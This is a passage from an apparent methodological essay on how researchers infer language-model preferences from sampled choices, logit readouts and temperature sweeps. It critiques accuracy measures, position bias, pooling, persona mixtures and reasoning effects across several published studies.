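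Mazeika and colleagues judge the fit by its accuracy on test pairs. They reduce each observed and predicted split to a winner and count how often the two winners match. Accuracy rises with the size of the language model, and they conclude that larger models have more coherent values.

High accuracy is some evidence of ordered preferences, since a model whose preferences were random, or circular like those of Jim's adviser, would score badly. But converting each split into a winner discards the size of the split. If the kayak wins 70% of the time, predictions of 51% and 99% both count as correct. Accuracy therefore tests whether the majority choices follow one order, but not how far apart the options are.

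Given enough answers per pair, a Bradley–Terry chooser, a chooser with a firm ranking that sometimes picks at random, and a 70–30 mixture of two characters with opposite rankings would all score 100%. The order fitted to the mixture matches the majority character's ranking exactly, so it reverses every preference of the other character.

A fit can be badly wrong about a split and still count as correct. Suppose half the samples come from an outdoor character who values a kayak at 3.2 and a canoe at 3, and half from an indoor character who values them at −2.8 and −3. Both characters always choose the kayak. The kayak's mean is 0.2, the canoe's is 0, and each has a σ of 3. Because the Thurstonian formula treats the two values as independent, it predicts that the kayak wins only 52% of the time. The true figure is 100%, but the prediction still counts as correct under the accuracy measure. Comparing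 predicted shares with observed shares would reveal the error.

The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* have a similar limit. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the labels from A and B to Red and Blue, and embedded the questions in software logs. The mean scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But a persona mixture would also produce this correlation, provided the proportions of the characters stayed roughly constant.

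Some studies use stricter tests. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function, measured in money, can fit every type of question at once, and uses resampling to estimate how much misfit to expect by chance. It concludes that the judgments are not self-consistent. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, checks its Bradley–Terry scores on pairs left out of the fit. It also compares the number of cycles with the number those scores would produce through noise alone. A mixture that matches Bradley–Terry on every pair would still pass the film study's checks. Chawla and colleagues take a more direct approach, fitting a rival model with several rankings and comparing how well the two models predict.

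### Ten answers per pair

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a model's preference on a single pair. If the model's true probability of choosing the kayak over the horse is 70%, it will pick the kayak five times or fewer in about 15% of batches of ten. If the true probability is 50%, about a third of batches will still show a 70–30 split or a stronger one, with half of those favoring the kayak and half the horse.

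A model that chooses the kayak with a true rate of 70% is only 2.3 times as likely to pick it exactly seven times out of ten as a model with a true rate of 50%. A researcher needs about fifty answers to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart at the usual 5% significance level. Sampling error affects the fitted means less, because each outcome appears in many pairs and the errors tend to average out.

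Repeating the question at temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem. The film study asks about each sampled pair ten times at that setting and requires at least 95% agreement. This is a reasonable check on the procedure, but at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable letter, so a 70–30 split in favor of the kayak would produce "kayak" all ten times.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the whole design to GPT-5.1. He developed 48 teaching principles with a panel of experts and wrote three scenarios for each, one following the principle, one neutral and one contradicting it. He presented all 10,296 pairs of the 144 scenarios to the model in German, ten times each, five in each order. The Thurstonian fit predicted the winner correctly in 92.79% of pairs, and only 22 of 10,000 random triples formed a cycle. Autenrieth concludes that the answers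 reflect "structured value orientations", including a clear preference for emotional responsiveness, on which his experts disagreed.

The accuracy figure covers the same pairs he used for the fit, but with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers for 10,296 pairs, overfitting can't explain much of it. The choice of scenarios matters more. Two-thirds of the pairs compare different kinds of scenario, such as one that follows a principle and one that contradicts another principle. GPT-5.1's favorite scenario has the AI adapt automatically for users with visual impairments, and its least favorite has it portray Western culture as superior. Almost any character GPT-5.1 might enact would make the same choice between those two, so success on such pairs is weak evidence about whether there is one chooser or several.

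GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times on 7,606 pairs and split exactly five–five on 1,018. The other 1,672 pairs fell in between. Ten fair coin flips split five–five only about 25% of the time, and nearly all the rest of the time they give some other mixed result. So even if all 1,672 in-between pairs came from coin flips, coin flips would account for only about 550 of the ties. The obvious explanation for the other 470 or so is that GPT-5.1 gave the same letter whichever order the options were in, which produces a tie every time.

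### Pooling the two orders

Suppose a model picks the kayak 100% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The model would produce these rates if it named whichever option came first in 60% of its answers and chose the kayak regardless of order in the other 40%. A second model that flipped a fair coin in that 60% instead would pick the kayak 70% of the time in both positions. Both models average 70% when the two orders are pooled, but reporting each order separately would distinguish them.

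Ten answers would not be enough, though. With five questions in each order, the pattern above would appear as five kayak choices in one order and two in the other. If the true rate were 70% in both orders and the kayak were chosen seven times in total, those choices would still split five and two, in either direction, one time in six.

Another way to correct for order is to average the log-odds instead of the percentages. Suppose listing the kayak first raises its log-odds by a constant, and listing it second lowers them by the same amount. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders then cancels the effect of position and recovers the underlying preference, whereas averaging the percentages does not.

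| Kayak's share when first | Kayak's share when second | Pooled share | Share with the constant push removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 99% | 41% | 70% | 89% |

Pooling can hide a preference almost completely when the push is large. For example, a model might choose the kayak 88% of the time if position didn't matter. With a push of 5 towards the first option, it picks the kayak nearly always when it is listed first and 5% of the time when it is listed second, so the pooled result is 52%.

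Autenrieth follows Mazeika and colleagues in treating sticking to one letter as indifference. GPT-4o's choices between money and a car fit that account, and Buchanan and Foster find that instability in their models' choices becomes observable only near indifference. But a constant bias toward one letter would produce the same pattern, and "near" can cover a wide range. The car's dollar value to GPT-4o could lie anywhere between $1,000 and $10,000. The same problem affects the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues compute from the scores, including their report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They set each rate where two fitted scores are equal, and a bias toward one letter can make them appear equal over a range of quantities.

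Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, challenge the reading of an even split as indifference. They gave nine models 18 moral and workplace dilemmas, 20 times with the options in each order, and counted a dilemma as locked if the model's majority answer was the same letter in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so each option received 50% of its pooled answers.

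DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas when it had to answer with a bare letter and had little room to reason. With reasoning enabled, it was locked on only four. Won and colleagues also measured how far each model's pooled choices were from even, on a scale from 0 (always 50–50) to 1 (always unanimous). DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 with reasoning. If a lock means indifference, DeepSeek was indifferent on all 18 dilemmas until reasoning led it to form clear preferences.

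That is possible, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers given after reasoning are the model's true values. The results for Opus are harder to reconcile with indifference. When they moved it from Anthropic's command-line client to the API, with reasoning off in both, its locked dilemmas fell from 11 to 7 and its score rose from 0.34 to 0.66. If the model's apparent indifference depends on which client sends the question, it is weak evidence about what the model values.

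A lock therefore doesn't always indicate indifference. A lock near the balance point does show that the preference is weak relative to the model's bias toward a letter, but that bias may be strong. One remedy is to add an option for indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "equal" and "depends" to the two actions in each dilemma and reports how often models choose them. A model that chooses "A" in both orders because it is indifferent should switch to "equal" when that option is available.

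### One chooser by assumption

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* asks models to book hotel rooms for a user. Reusens, Goethals and two coauthors combined view, floor, club access, minibar, phone, cancellation terms and price into 480 rooms, which they paired to make 240 dilemmas. They then fitted a multinomial logit, which is Luce's formula with each room's utility written as a weighted sum of its features. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the model's willingness to pay for it. For club access, the estimate was HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with HK$437 for human guests in an earlier study. Shortening the prompt's description of the club reduced Llama's figure to HK$864.

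This study gives position its own term in the formula instead of averaging it out, and treats it as a bias that undermines the estimates. Based on the study's coefficients, appearing first had an effect on Llama's choices equivalent to about HK$960, nearly twice the effect of a harbor view. For Gemini, the equivalent was about HK$100.

The formula also assumes one set of weights per language model. The paper rejects a mixed logit, which would let the weights vary, arguing that each answer is an independent draw from a single distribution and so the variation is only sampling noise. The premise is true, at least for fresh conversations, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If 70% of answers came from a thrifty character and 30% from one who loves hotel clubs, each answer would still be an independent draw from a single distribution, which would be a mixture of the two characters' distributions.

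The argument also fits poorly with the experiment, because the main runs used temperature 0, where there is almost no sampling noise. The paper acknowledges this later in the same section and attributes the randomness to unobserved differences between dilemmas. The error term then covers whatever the weighted sum leaves out, such as a minibar that affects the model's choice only when the room is cheap. It has little to do with whether one character or several would answer the same dilemma, and temperature 0 would hide a minority character in any case.

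If there were a mixture, the single set of weights could mislead. Suppose the thrifty character would always pay up to HK$200 for club access, and the club-lover up to HK$2,000. With prices spread evenly over a wide enough range, the fitted formula would put the model's willingness to pay at about HK$740, the weighted average, even though the thrifty character would always refuse that price and the club-lover would always accept it.

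The study's persona prompts show that one network can choose according to very different weights. When the prompt described the user as a business traveler whose company was paying, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose above HK$92,000. When it described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room. These personas described the user and were stated in the prompt, so the results don't show that the model itself drifts between characters when the prompt mentions none. A later paper, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), lists higher temperature alongside user profiles as a possible source of differences between agents, which is hard to reconcile with treating all variation within one model as noise.

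The researchers could have tested their assumption of a single set of weights. They ran all 240 dilemmas ten more times in each order at temperature 0.7 and found broadly similar average willingness to pay, but a stable mixture would also reproduce those averages. With the 4,800 extra answers per model, they could have fitted a mixed logit and the simpler formula to some of the answers and compared how well each predicted the rest. Better predictions from the mixed logit would not have shown that the model contains distinct characters, but equally good predictions from both would have given the single set of weights some support.

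## Reading answer probabilities directly

When the answer is a single letter, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of sampling answers, because the network computes a probability for every possible next token before the software draws one. This method is called an answer-probability readout. One pass gives the exact probabilities that a hundred sampled answers would only estimate.

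The two probabilities usually add up to slightly less than one, because the network gives some probability to other tokens, such as "I" or "Neither". Suppose the kayak's letter gets 66.5%, the horse's letter 28.5%, and everything else 5%. Renormalising, which means dividing each of the first two figures by their sum, gives a split of 70% to 30% among replies that name an option.

Renormalising is harmless if nearly all the probability goes to the options. In the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested on moral choices, the two answer labels together received between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability on average. But in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, the total probability of valid answers fell as low as 21% in the conditions kept for analysis. At 21%, a renormalised 70–30 split would mean that the model gives one option in about 15% of replies and the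 other in about 6%, and the remaining 79% might be refusals.

Reading the answer probabilities directly removes sampling error. Measuring a 70% choice probability to within one percentage point takes about 8,000 sampled answers, but a direct readout takes only one forward pass. Testing whether a saddle shifts the kayak's share from 70% to 61% took about 860 sampled answers. A readout needs four passes, one with the saddle and one without it for each order of the options.

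Reading the probabilities directly still does not show which explanation of a 70–30 split is correct, because they all predict the same readout. The readout is also exact for only one wording of the question.

### When the choice comes later in the reply

Many replies include other words before the choice. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. Typical replies began "I would choose" or "Based on the information provided, I would choose", followed by the brand. Sun and Zhang look for the pivot token, the first token that determines which option the reply names. They renormalise the probabilities at that point and call the result "model belief". The term refers to the model's probabilities for its own answer, not to beliefs about the diapers.

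They prove that averaging these probabilities over many runs gives the same figure as counting choices. Given the words before the pivot, the chance that the reply names Pampers equals the renormalised probability of Pampers at the pivot. Averaging that chance over all possible openings gives the overall choice probability. The proof requires temperature 1 and no truncation, because other settings change how often each opening occurs.

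Averaging probabilities also gives a stable estimate in fewer runs than counting choices, because each run contributes a value such as 0.7 instead of a 0 or 1. Sun and Zhang varied the price of Pampers over 16 levels and ran each prompt 1,000 times. To estimate price sensitivity to within 10% of the full-data estimate, with 95% confidence, they needed 5 runs per price using probabilities and 93 using choices. To get within 5%, they needed 16 and 383.

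In their data, the variance of the choices across runs averaged 0.111 and the variance of the pivot probabilities averaged 0.0046, so the words before the pivot accounted for only about 4% of the variation in GPT-4o's choices. The draw of the brand name accounted for the rest. If characters with firm and opposite tastes had alternated between runs and had shown themselves in the opening words, those words would have accounted for close to 100% of the variation. This is decent evidence against alternating characters in these short replies, but it doesn't exclude characters that the network averages within a single computation.

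### Logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster argue most explicitly for treating a readout as a measure of preference. In their random utility model, each token's total utility is its logit *u* plus the temperature τ times an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution. The probability that a draw falls below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)).

The proof starts by fixing the shock to one token, say the kayak's letter. The chance that every other token's total falls below the kayak's is then a product of terms of that form. Averaging the product over all possible values of the kayak's shock leaves

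P(*i*) = 1 / Σⱼ exp( (*u*(*j*) − *u*(*i*)) / τ ),

where the sum runs over every token, including *i* itself. This is the softmax formula with numerator and denominator divided by exp(*u*(*i*)/τ). If the kayak leads the horse by 0.85, the temperature is 1 and no other token matters, the sum is 1 + exp(−0.85), or 1.43, and the kayak's probability is 70%.

The result isn't evidence of graded preference, because it would hold whatever produced the split. Any set of positive probabilities is the softmax of its own logarithms. A weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a random utility representation, in which the utility of heads is 0.85 higher than that of tails. So does a network that averages one chooser that firmly prefers the kayak with another that firmly prefers the horse. Buchanan and Foster note that the ranking within a single menu is transitive by construction, so only comparisons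 between menus can test anything.

To get from logits to preferences they need a further assumption:

*u*(*i*) = κ*V*(*i*) + ζ.

Here *V* is the value of the option, κ converts value into logits and must be the same for every menu, and ζ shifts all the logits in one prompt equally, so it cancels out. For this to describe a preference between portfolios, *V* must depend on the portfolio that the letter stands for, not on the letter or its position in the list. Most of their experiments test whether this holds.

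### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked seven open-weight models and five commercial ones to choose between two financial portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Each model had to complete the words "I choose Option" with one letter. For the open models, they read the logits, adding up the variants of each label (Llama 3.1 has seven tokens that count as "A"). For the commercial models, they mostly sampled answers. They scored every model on six indices, each from 0 to 1.

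| Index | What earns a perfect score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the listed labels | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios split 50–50 | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves from worse than a reference to better, the choice passes through 50–50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
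| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 (four models) |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a plainly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Buchanan and Foster corrected the last four indices for position by averaging the log-odds from the two orders. The models scored well on the indices that depend only on which option is more probable. Like Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy figures, those indices don't measure the size of a split, so high scores show only that the models ranked the portfolios fairly consistently.

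The models did much worse on the indices that depend on size. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter at least 95% of the probability on average. In a study without counterbalancing, that would look like a very strong preference. On the index for the irrelevant third portfolio, both Claude models scored about 0.5. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of 1.1 in log-odds, which would turn a 70–30 split into roughly 88–12 or 44–56.

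Sampling error probably exaggerates the problem for the commercial models, because odds estimated from a few dozen answers would appear to change even if the true odds stayed the same. But the open models have no sampling error, and one of them has the lowest score.

A model can also score well on these two indices by being indecisive. One that flipped a fair coin every time would score 1 on both. Among the open models, the three whose logits respond least to value have the three best independence scores, so some of the apparent consistency is just insensitivity to value. Buchanan and Foster saw the same effect when they trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have different values of κ. Raising κ from 1 to 4 cut the independence score from 0.95 to 0.50.

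Splits are also hard to compare between models because the estimates of κ differ. An extra percentage point of risk-adjusted return raises an option's logit by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. A 70–30 split would correspond to an advantage of 0.6 points for Gemma and 22 points for Llama.

Buchanan and Foster's formula for value is expected return minus a penalty for risk. All twelve models were risk-averse. On menus chosen to give precise estimates, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' log-odds, compared with 48% to 71% on randomly chosen menus. The two options on a random menu differ less in value, so errors of the same size make up a larger share of the variation, but sampling error can't explain any of the remaining variation.

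Position mattered most when the options were close. In 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the open models never chose the same position in both orders. They did so in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs built to have equal utility. Even after the correction for position, the log-odds in the equal-utility pairs had an average absolute value of 1.8, equivalent to an 86–14 split. That average covers models with very different values of κ, but the kayak's lead of 0.85 is less than half of it.

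The position effect varied from menu to menu. In Qwen 3 8B, it favored the first option by 0.30 on average over one set of menus and the second option by about 1 over another. A correction estimated from other questions could therefore increase the error, so each pair needs to be measured in both orders.

Buchanan and Foster also checked that their method finds a graded utility when there is one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B so that its logit gaps followed the formula with a risk aversion of 0.0045, then tested it on new menus. They recovered a value of 0.0046, the formula explained over 99% of the variation, and the model split its choices almost evenly between identical portfolios. Because they trained the logits directly, the result is weak evidence about how ordinary models work, but it shows what readouts from a graded chooser would look like. The untrained models' readouts do not closely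 match this pattern.

### First tokens and written answers

Reading probabilities at the first token assumes that the reply would start with the answer. In the diaper study, replies usually started with "I". Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in the open models by writing "I choose Option" at the start of the model's own reply, which makes a letter the natural continuation. But they then measure how the model completes a sentence it might not have started.

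Without such a device, the first-token readout and the written answer can disagree. Wang, Ma and colleagues state in the title of a 2024 paper, cited in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), that first-token probabilities "do not match text answers in instruction-tuned language models". Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, often also teaches it a standard way to open a reply. A model that would write "I'd go with the horse", meaning option B, can still assign "A" a higher probability than "B" at the first token.

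A very high first-token probability may reflect only that habit. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers to math problems with less likely tokens. In the version of Gemma 4 31B without instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely opening token to 55% with the twentieth most likely. The instruction-tuned version gave nearly all its probability to one opening token, yet it was right about as often when it had to start with another, so its first-token probabilities barely predicted whether its answer would be right.

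Short and long answers can also express different values. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had models choose an action in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and inferred from the choices how much weight each model gave to values such as honesty and privacy. They then asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma, with the most important values first, and inferred the weights again from the order. The two sets of weights correlated only weakly in all five model families.

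Some of that gap must come from the measurements, since a choice between two actions is very different data from the order of ten arguments. Long answers to the same prompt also varied between samples, which limits how well they can correlate with any other measure. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. But even when the method was the same, the weights correlated weakly between long answers of different lengths. A 70–30 readout on a one-letter question is therefore weak evidence about what the model would recommend in a full page of advice.

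### Reading the answer after reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the readout at the final letter depends on what the reasoning says. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the overall probability of an answer as an average over every text the model might write on the way:

P(kayak) = Σ P(*c*) × P(kayak | *c*),

where *c* stands for one complete piece of reasoning. If 70% of runs end with a 99% probability of the kayak and the other 30% end with 1%, the overall figure is 69.6%, but a readout in any single run gives either 99% or 1%. Someone who read just one run would conclude that the model had almost no doubt.

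Averaging the final readouts over many runs gives the right answer but needs almost as many runs as counting choices. In this example it would save about 5% of the runs, compared with a roughly twentyfold saving in the diaper study. Sun and Zhang warn of two other difficulties in applying their method to reasoning models. Providers may hide the reasoning, and a model may name several options while weighing them, which makes the pivot hard to find.

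The near-certainty at the end comes largely from the text before it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) showed this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A model reasoned about a math problem and answered it, then did so again with the earlier text still in its context. The first answer carried some real uncertainty, but after a single round the probability of the answer tokens rose close to 100%. A single piece of reasoning has a milder version of the same effect, even if it never states the answer explicitly. The final probability then measures how strongly the preceding text points to an option, which is a poor guide to how much the model values that option.

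Readouts earlier in the reasoning are more informative. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) had models complete an answer from successive points in reasoning about competition math problems. Completions from different points in the same text could reach different answers, and they varied more when the final answer was wrong. The same procedure could find the sentence at which the kayak's share jumps from 70% to 99%. If the jump comes at an assumption that the recipient lives by a river, doubt about the facts becomes a better explanation for the split than a weak preference. The researcher would need many full continuations from each point, because forcing an immediate answer would cut off reasoning that might have changed it.

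Reasoning doesn't reliably remove the effect of position either. Won and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash stuck to one letter far less often once it could reason. But Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning strengthened the position effect in four small open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias towards the first option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. All log-odds tend to grow after reasoning, but the position effect grew by a larger factor than the value effect in each of the four models.

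### Which systems allow a readout

Anyone can run an open-weight model and record every logit. Commercial systems vary in how many token probabilities they provide. Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues obtained the 5 most probable tokens from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, the 8 most probable from Grok 4.1 Fast, and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out Claude because Anthropic provides no token probabilities. They also had to turn reasoning off in every model, because they could not extract the probabilities after a model had reasoned.

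Access to token probabilities changes over time, and published accounts of it conflict. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* reported in June 2025 that Gemini did not provide them, but Wasson and colleagues obtained them from Gemini within a year. Buchanan and Foster write that OpenAI's interface doesn't provide them either, although Sun and Zhang had already collected them from GPT-4o by enabling a setting in the request. Buchanan and Foster report that Claude provides none, as do Wasson and colleagues, which leaves repeated sampling as the only method for Claude.

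A short list of the most likely tokens is usually enough for a question with two options. If the less likely letter isn't on the list, its probability must be lower than that of the last token shown, so the researcher knows only an upper limit. This hardly matters for a 70–30 split, but it makes the log-odds of a very lopsided choice impossible to calculate.

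## Experiments that change temperature and truncation

Researchers often test whether a preference is robust by changing the temperature, the number by which the software divides the logits before it draws a token. When the answer is a single letter, the result is predictable, because the choice probabilities at one temperature determine those at every other.

### One-letter answers

At temperature *T*, softmax gives each option a probability proportional to exp(*u*/*T*), where *u* is its logit. Dividing the kayak's probability by the horse's cancels everything else:

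P(kayak) / P(horse) = exp( (*u*(kayak) − *u*(horse)) / *T* ).

The log-odds at temperature *T* are therefore the log-odds at temperature 1 divided by *T*. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead. The last column of the table adds the bicycle, for a model that follows Bradley–Terry and picks the horse over the bicycle 70% of the time at temperature 1.

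| Temperature | Log-odds, kayak against horse | Kayak over horse | Kayak over bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 60% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 4.24 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0 | no finite value | 100% | 100% |

Truncation, which drops the less likely tokens before the draw, works more abruptly. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With a 70–30 split, top-p sampling removes the horse if *p* is 0.7 or lower and otherwise leaves the split unchanged. A top-p of 0.9 would therefore preserve a 70–30 split but turn 92–8 into 100–0. Temperature and truncation can also combine. If the software applies temperature first, a temperature of 0.5 raises the kayak from 70% to 84%, and a top-p of 0.8 then removes the horse.

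Temperature has the same effect whatever the reason for the kayak's higher logit. When the answer is one letter, any characters have already blended into a single pair of logits before the temperature applies, so the split changes even if each character always makes the same choice. Halving the temperature raises the kayak's share from 70% to 84%, whether the split comes from a persona mixture, a graded preference or a habit of saying "kayak". A temperature sweep on a one-letter question can therefore reveal a software fault, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

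Pooling the two orders of the options complicates the pattern, because lowering the temperature can then turn an apparent preference into apparent indifference. For example, at temperature 1 a model might pick the kayak 99% of the time when it comes first and 41% when it comes second, for a pooled share of 70%. The pooled share falls to 66% at temperature 0.5, 57% at 0.2, and 50% at 0, where the model always names the first option. A researcher can avoid this by multiplying the log-odds from each order by the temperature before averaging them.

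### When the model reasons first

The formula fails when the model writes something before it chooses. Suppose the first word of the reasoning determines the answer. One opening word, with a probability of 30%, always leads to the horse, and seven others, with 10% each, always lead to the kayak. At temperature 1, the model picks the kayak 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and renormalises them, and the kayak's share falls to 44%. At 0.2 it is 3%, and at 0 the model always picks the horse, because its opening word is the most likely. Raising the temperature to 2 would *increase* the kayak's share to 80%. A top-p of 0.5 would keep the horse's opening word and only two of the kayak's, so the model would pick the horse 60% of the time.

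The same thing could happen with one-letter answers if several tokens stand for one option, as seven do for "A" in Llama 3.1.

When a model reasons before choosing, it samples hundreds of tokens, and the temperature affects each one. A lower temperature can strengthen a 70–30 split between choices, reverse it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the likely texts branch.

A more useful experiment would change the temperature for the final letter only. If the model's probabilities for that letter are 70–30 in favor of the kayak after every piece of reasoning, then temperature 0 produces the kayak every time. If the model is instead nearly certain of the kayak after 70% of the reasoning texts and nearly certain of the horse after the rest, the split stays at 70–30. This would show whether the split arises during the reasoning or at the final letter, but not whether a change of character or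 a different factual assumption made the reasoning differ.

### Sweeps on real models

Mazeika and colleagues fitted their Thurstonian scores to answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures. The mean scores correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. For GPT-4o, changing the number of samples per prompt mattered more than changing the temperature.

The formula predicts a correlation roughly that high under every reading. Correlation ignores scale, so if halving the temperature doubled every gap between scores, the correlation would still be exactly 1. A Thurstonian fit can also account for sharper choices by shrinking the standard deviations without changing the means, and Mazeika and colleagues compared only the means. Their result supports the order and relative spacing of the outcomes, but a 70–30 preference could have become 99–1 without lowering the correlation.

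*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed temperature sweep, although it is mainly about how the writing task changes a model's preferences. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose between pairs drawn from 15 countries on six questions, including which has better vibes and which has a higher life expectancy. The model answered within five contexts, such as a news article or a vlog script, and could reason for up to 768 tokens first. The researchers ran each comparison 20 times at each temperature of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and once at temperature 0.

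| Temperature | Mean rank correlation with temperature 1 | Mean shift, in places out of 15 | Significant differences between contexts, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | 0.54 | not reported |
| 0.2 | 0.992 | 0.22 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.22 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.993 | 0.21 | 26 |
| 1 | – | – | 22 |

These stable rankings were not mathematically guaranteed, because the model reasoned before answering. The example of the kayak with seven weak openings shows that a ranking could have changed a great deal. The rankings stayed stable for this model and these questions, which is some evidence that the less likely lines of reasoning mostly favored the same countries as the more likely ones.

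Trhlik and colleagues also tested for differences between each lower temperature and temperature 1, and found 8 significant results in 150 tests, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. But their test (Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel) is suited to detecting shifts that go in the same direction across the 105 pairs of countries, so it could miss a substantial sharpening of the splits. Sharpening raises the first country's share where the model favors that country and lowers it where the model favors the second, and these changes largely cancel.

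They also left out comparisons in which the answer changed with the order of the options, about a fifth of the total. This filter alone makes a split more lopsided. If a model picks the kayak over the horse 70% of the time in either order, both answers are the kayak 49% of the time and the horse 9% of the time, so the kayak gets 84% of the consistent pairs, exactly as if the temperature had been halved. Reading a percentage from the filtered data as the strength of a preference would therefore overstate that preference.

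The differences between contexts are harder to interpret. There were more of them at every intermediate temperature than at temperature 1, although the count did not rise steadily as the temperature fell. One explanation is that low temperatures magnify small differences. If one context gives a 55–45 split at temperature 1 and another gives 45–55, the gap is 10 points. For a one-letter answer, the same logits would give a gap of 46 points at temperature 0.2, which is much easier to detect with 20 repeats. A rise in the count from 22 to 31 therefore doesn't show that context matters more at low temperatures, and some of the rise may be chance.

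Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, compared models with one another rather than comparing options. Each scenario offers two defensible actions at opposite ends of a cultural value, and a model's score is the share of its answers at one end. They ran eleven of their twenty models at a second temperature and report that the models kept the same order. The scores themselves moved by more than 20% of the scale across all their changes, which included role, topic, language and temperature.

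That order could have changed. Suppose one model picks the same end 60% of the time in every scenario, and another picks it 99% of the time in 65% of scenarios and 1% of the time in the others. They score 60% and about 65%. At temperature 0 the first would score 100% and the second would stay at 65%, reversing their order. So the finding is informative about the benchmark, but a model's rank is a poor measure of how strongly it prefers anything.

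In a study of design choices, temperature again made little difference, though probably for a different reason. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, took 78 tasks from 29 real preference tests with 2,073 participants and had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants. With temperature and top-p both at 1, the simulated participants' favorite design matched the real participants' favorite in 53% of tasks. They report that lowering either setting to 0.2 had minimal impact on the mismatch. But in those runs GPT-4.1 wrote the answers of 20 simulated participants at a time. A model can write a 14–6 vote in one reply at any temperature, much as it can write "70%". The split is then part of the model's description of an audience, so the formula for a single draw doesn't apply to it.

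### Stable rankings and unstable strengths

For one-letter answers with the options presented in a given order, temperature changes how far a split is from 50–50 but never which option is ahead, and an exact 50–50 split stays the same. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to answers at temperature 0.5 put the kayak 1.69 above the horse, and scores fitted at temperature 2 put it 0.42 above, but both rank the kayak, the horse and the bicycle in the same order. Reports that preferences are "stable across temperatures" usually concern this ranking, whereas the graded reading of a 70–30 split concerns the size of the gap between scores.

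The temperature also determines how sensitive a model appears to be. Sun and Zhang give a hypothetical example in which a model always outputs the more probable of their two diaper brands. If a price cut moves the probability of Pampers from 49% to 51%, the model switches brands and looks very responsive to price. If the cut moves it from 1% to 49%, the model's choice stays the same, even though this shift is more than fifty times larger in log-odds.

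The same problem appears at intermediate temperatures with the saddle, which makes the horse more attractive by 0.4 in log-odds. The saddle lowers the kayak's share by 9 percentage points at temperature 1, about 13 at 0.5 and about 5 at 2. At temperature 0 it doesn't change the share at all, and a researcher could mistake that for a firm preference.

### Is there a correct temperature?

If the size of a split depends on a setting that the user chooses, does any setting reveal something about the model itself? Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, address this question for credences, or degrees of belief. They argue that any credences a model has are presumably encoded in its weights, but the distribution of its answers depends partly on the temperature, which is not. If the temperature is arbitrary, the distribution therefore cannot reliably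 indicate credences.

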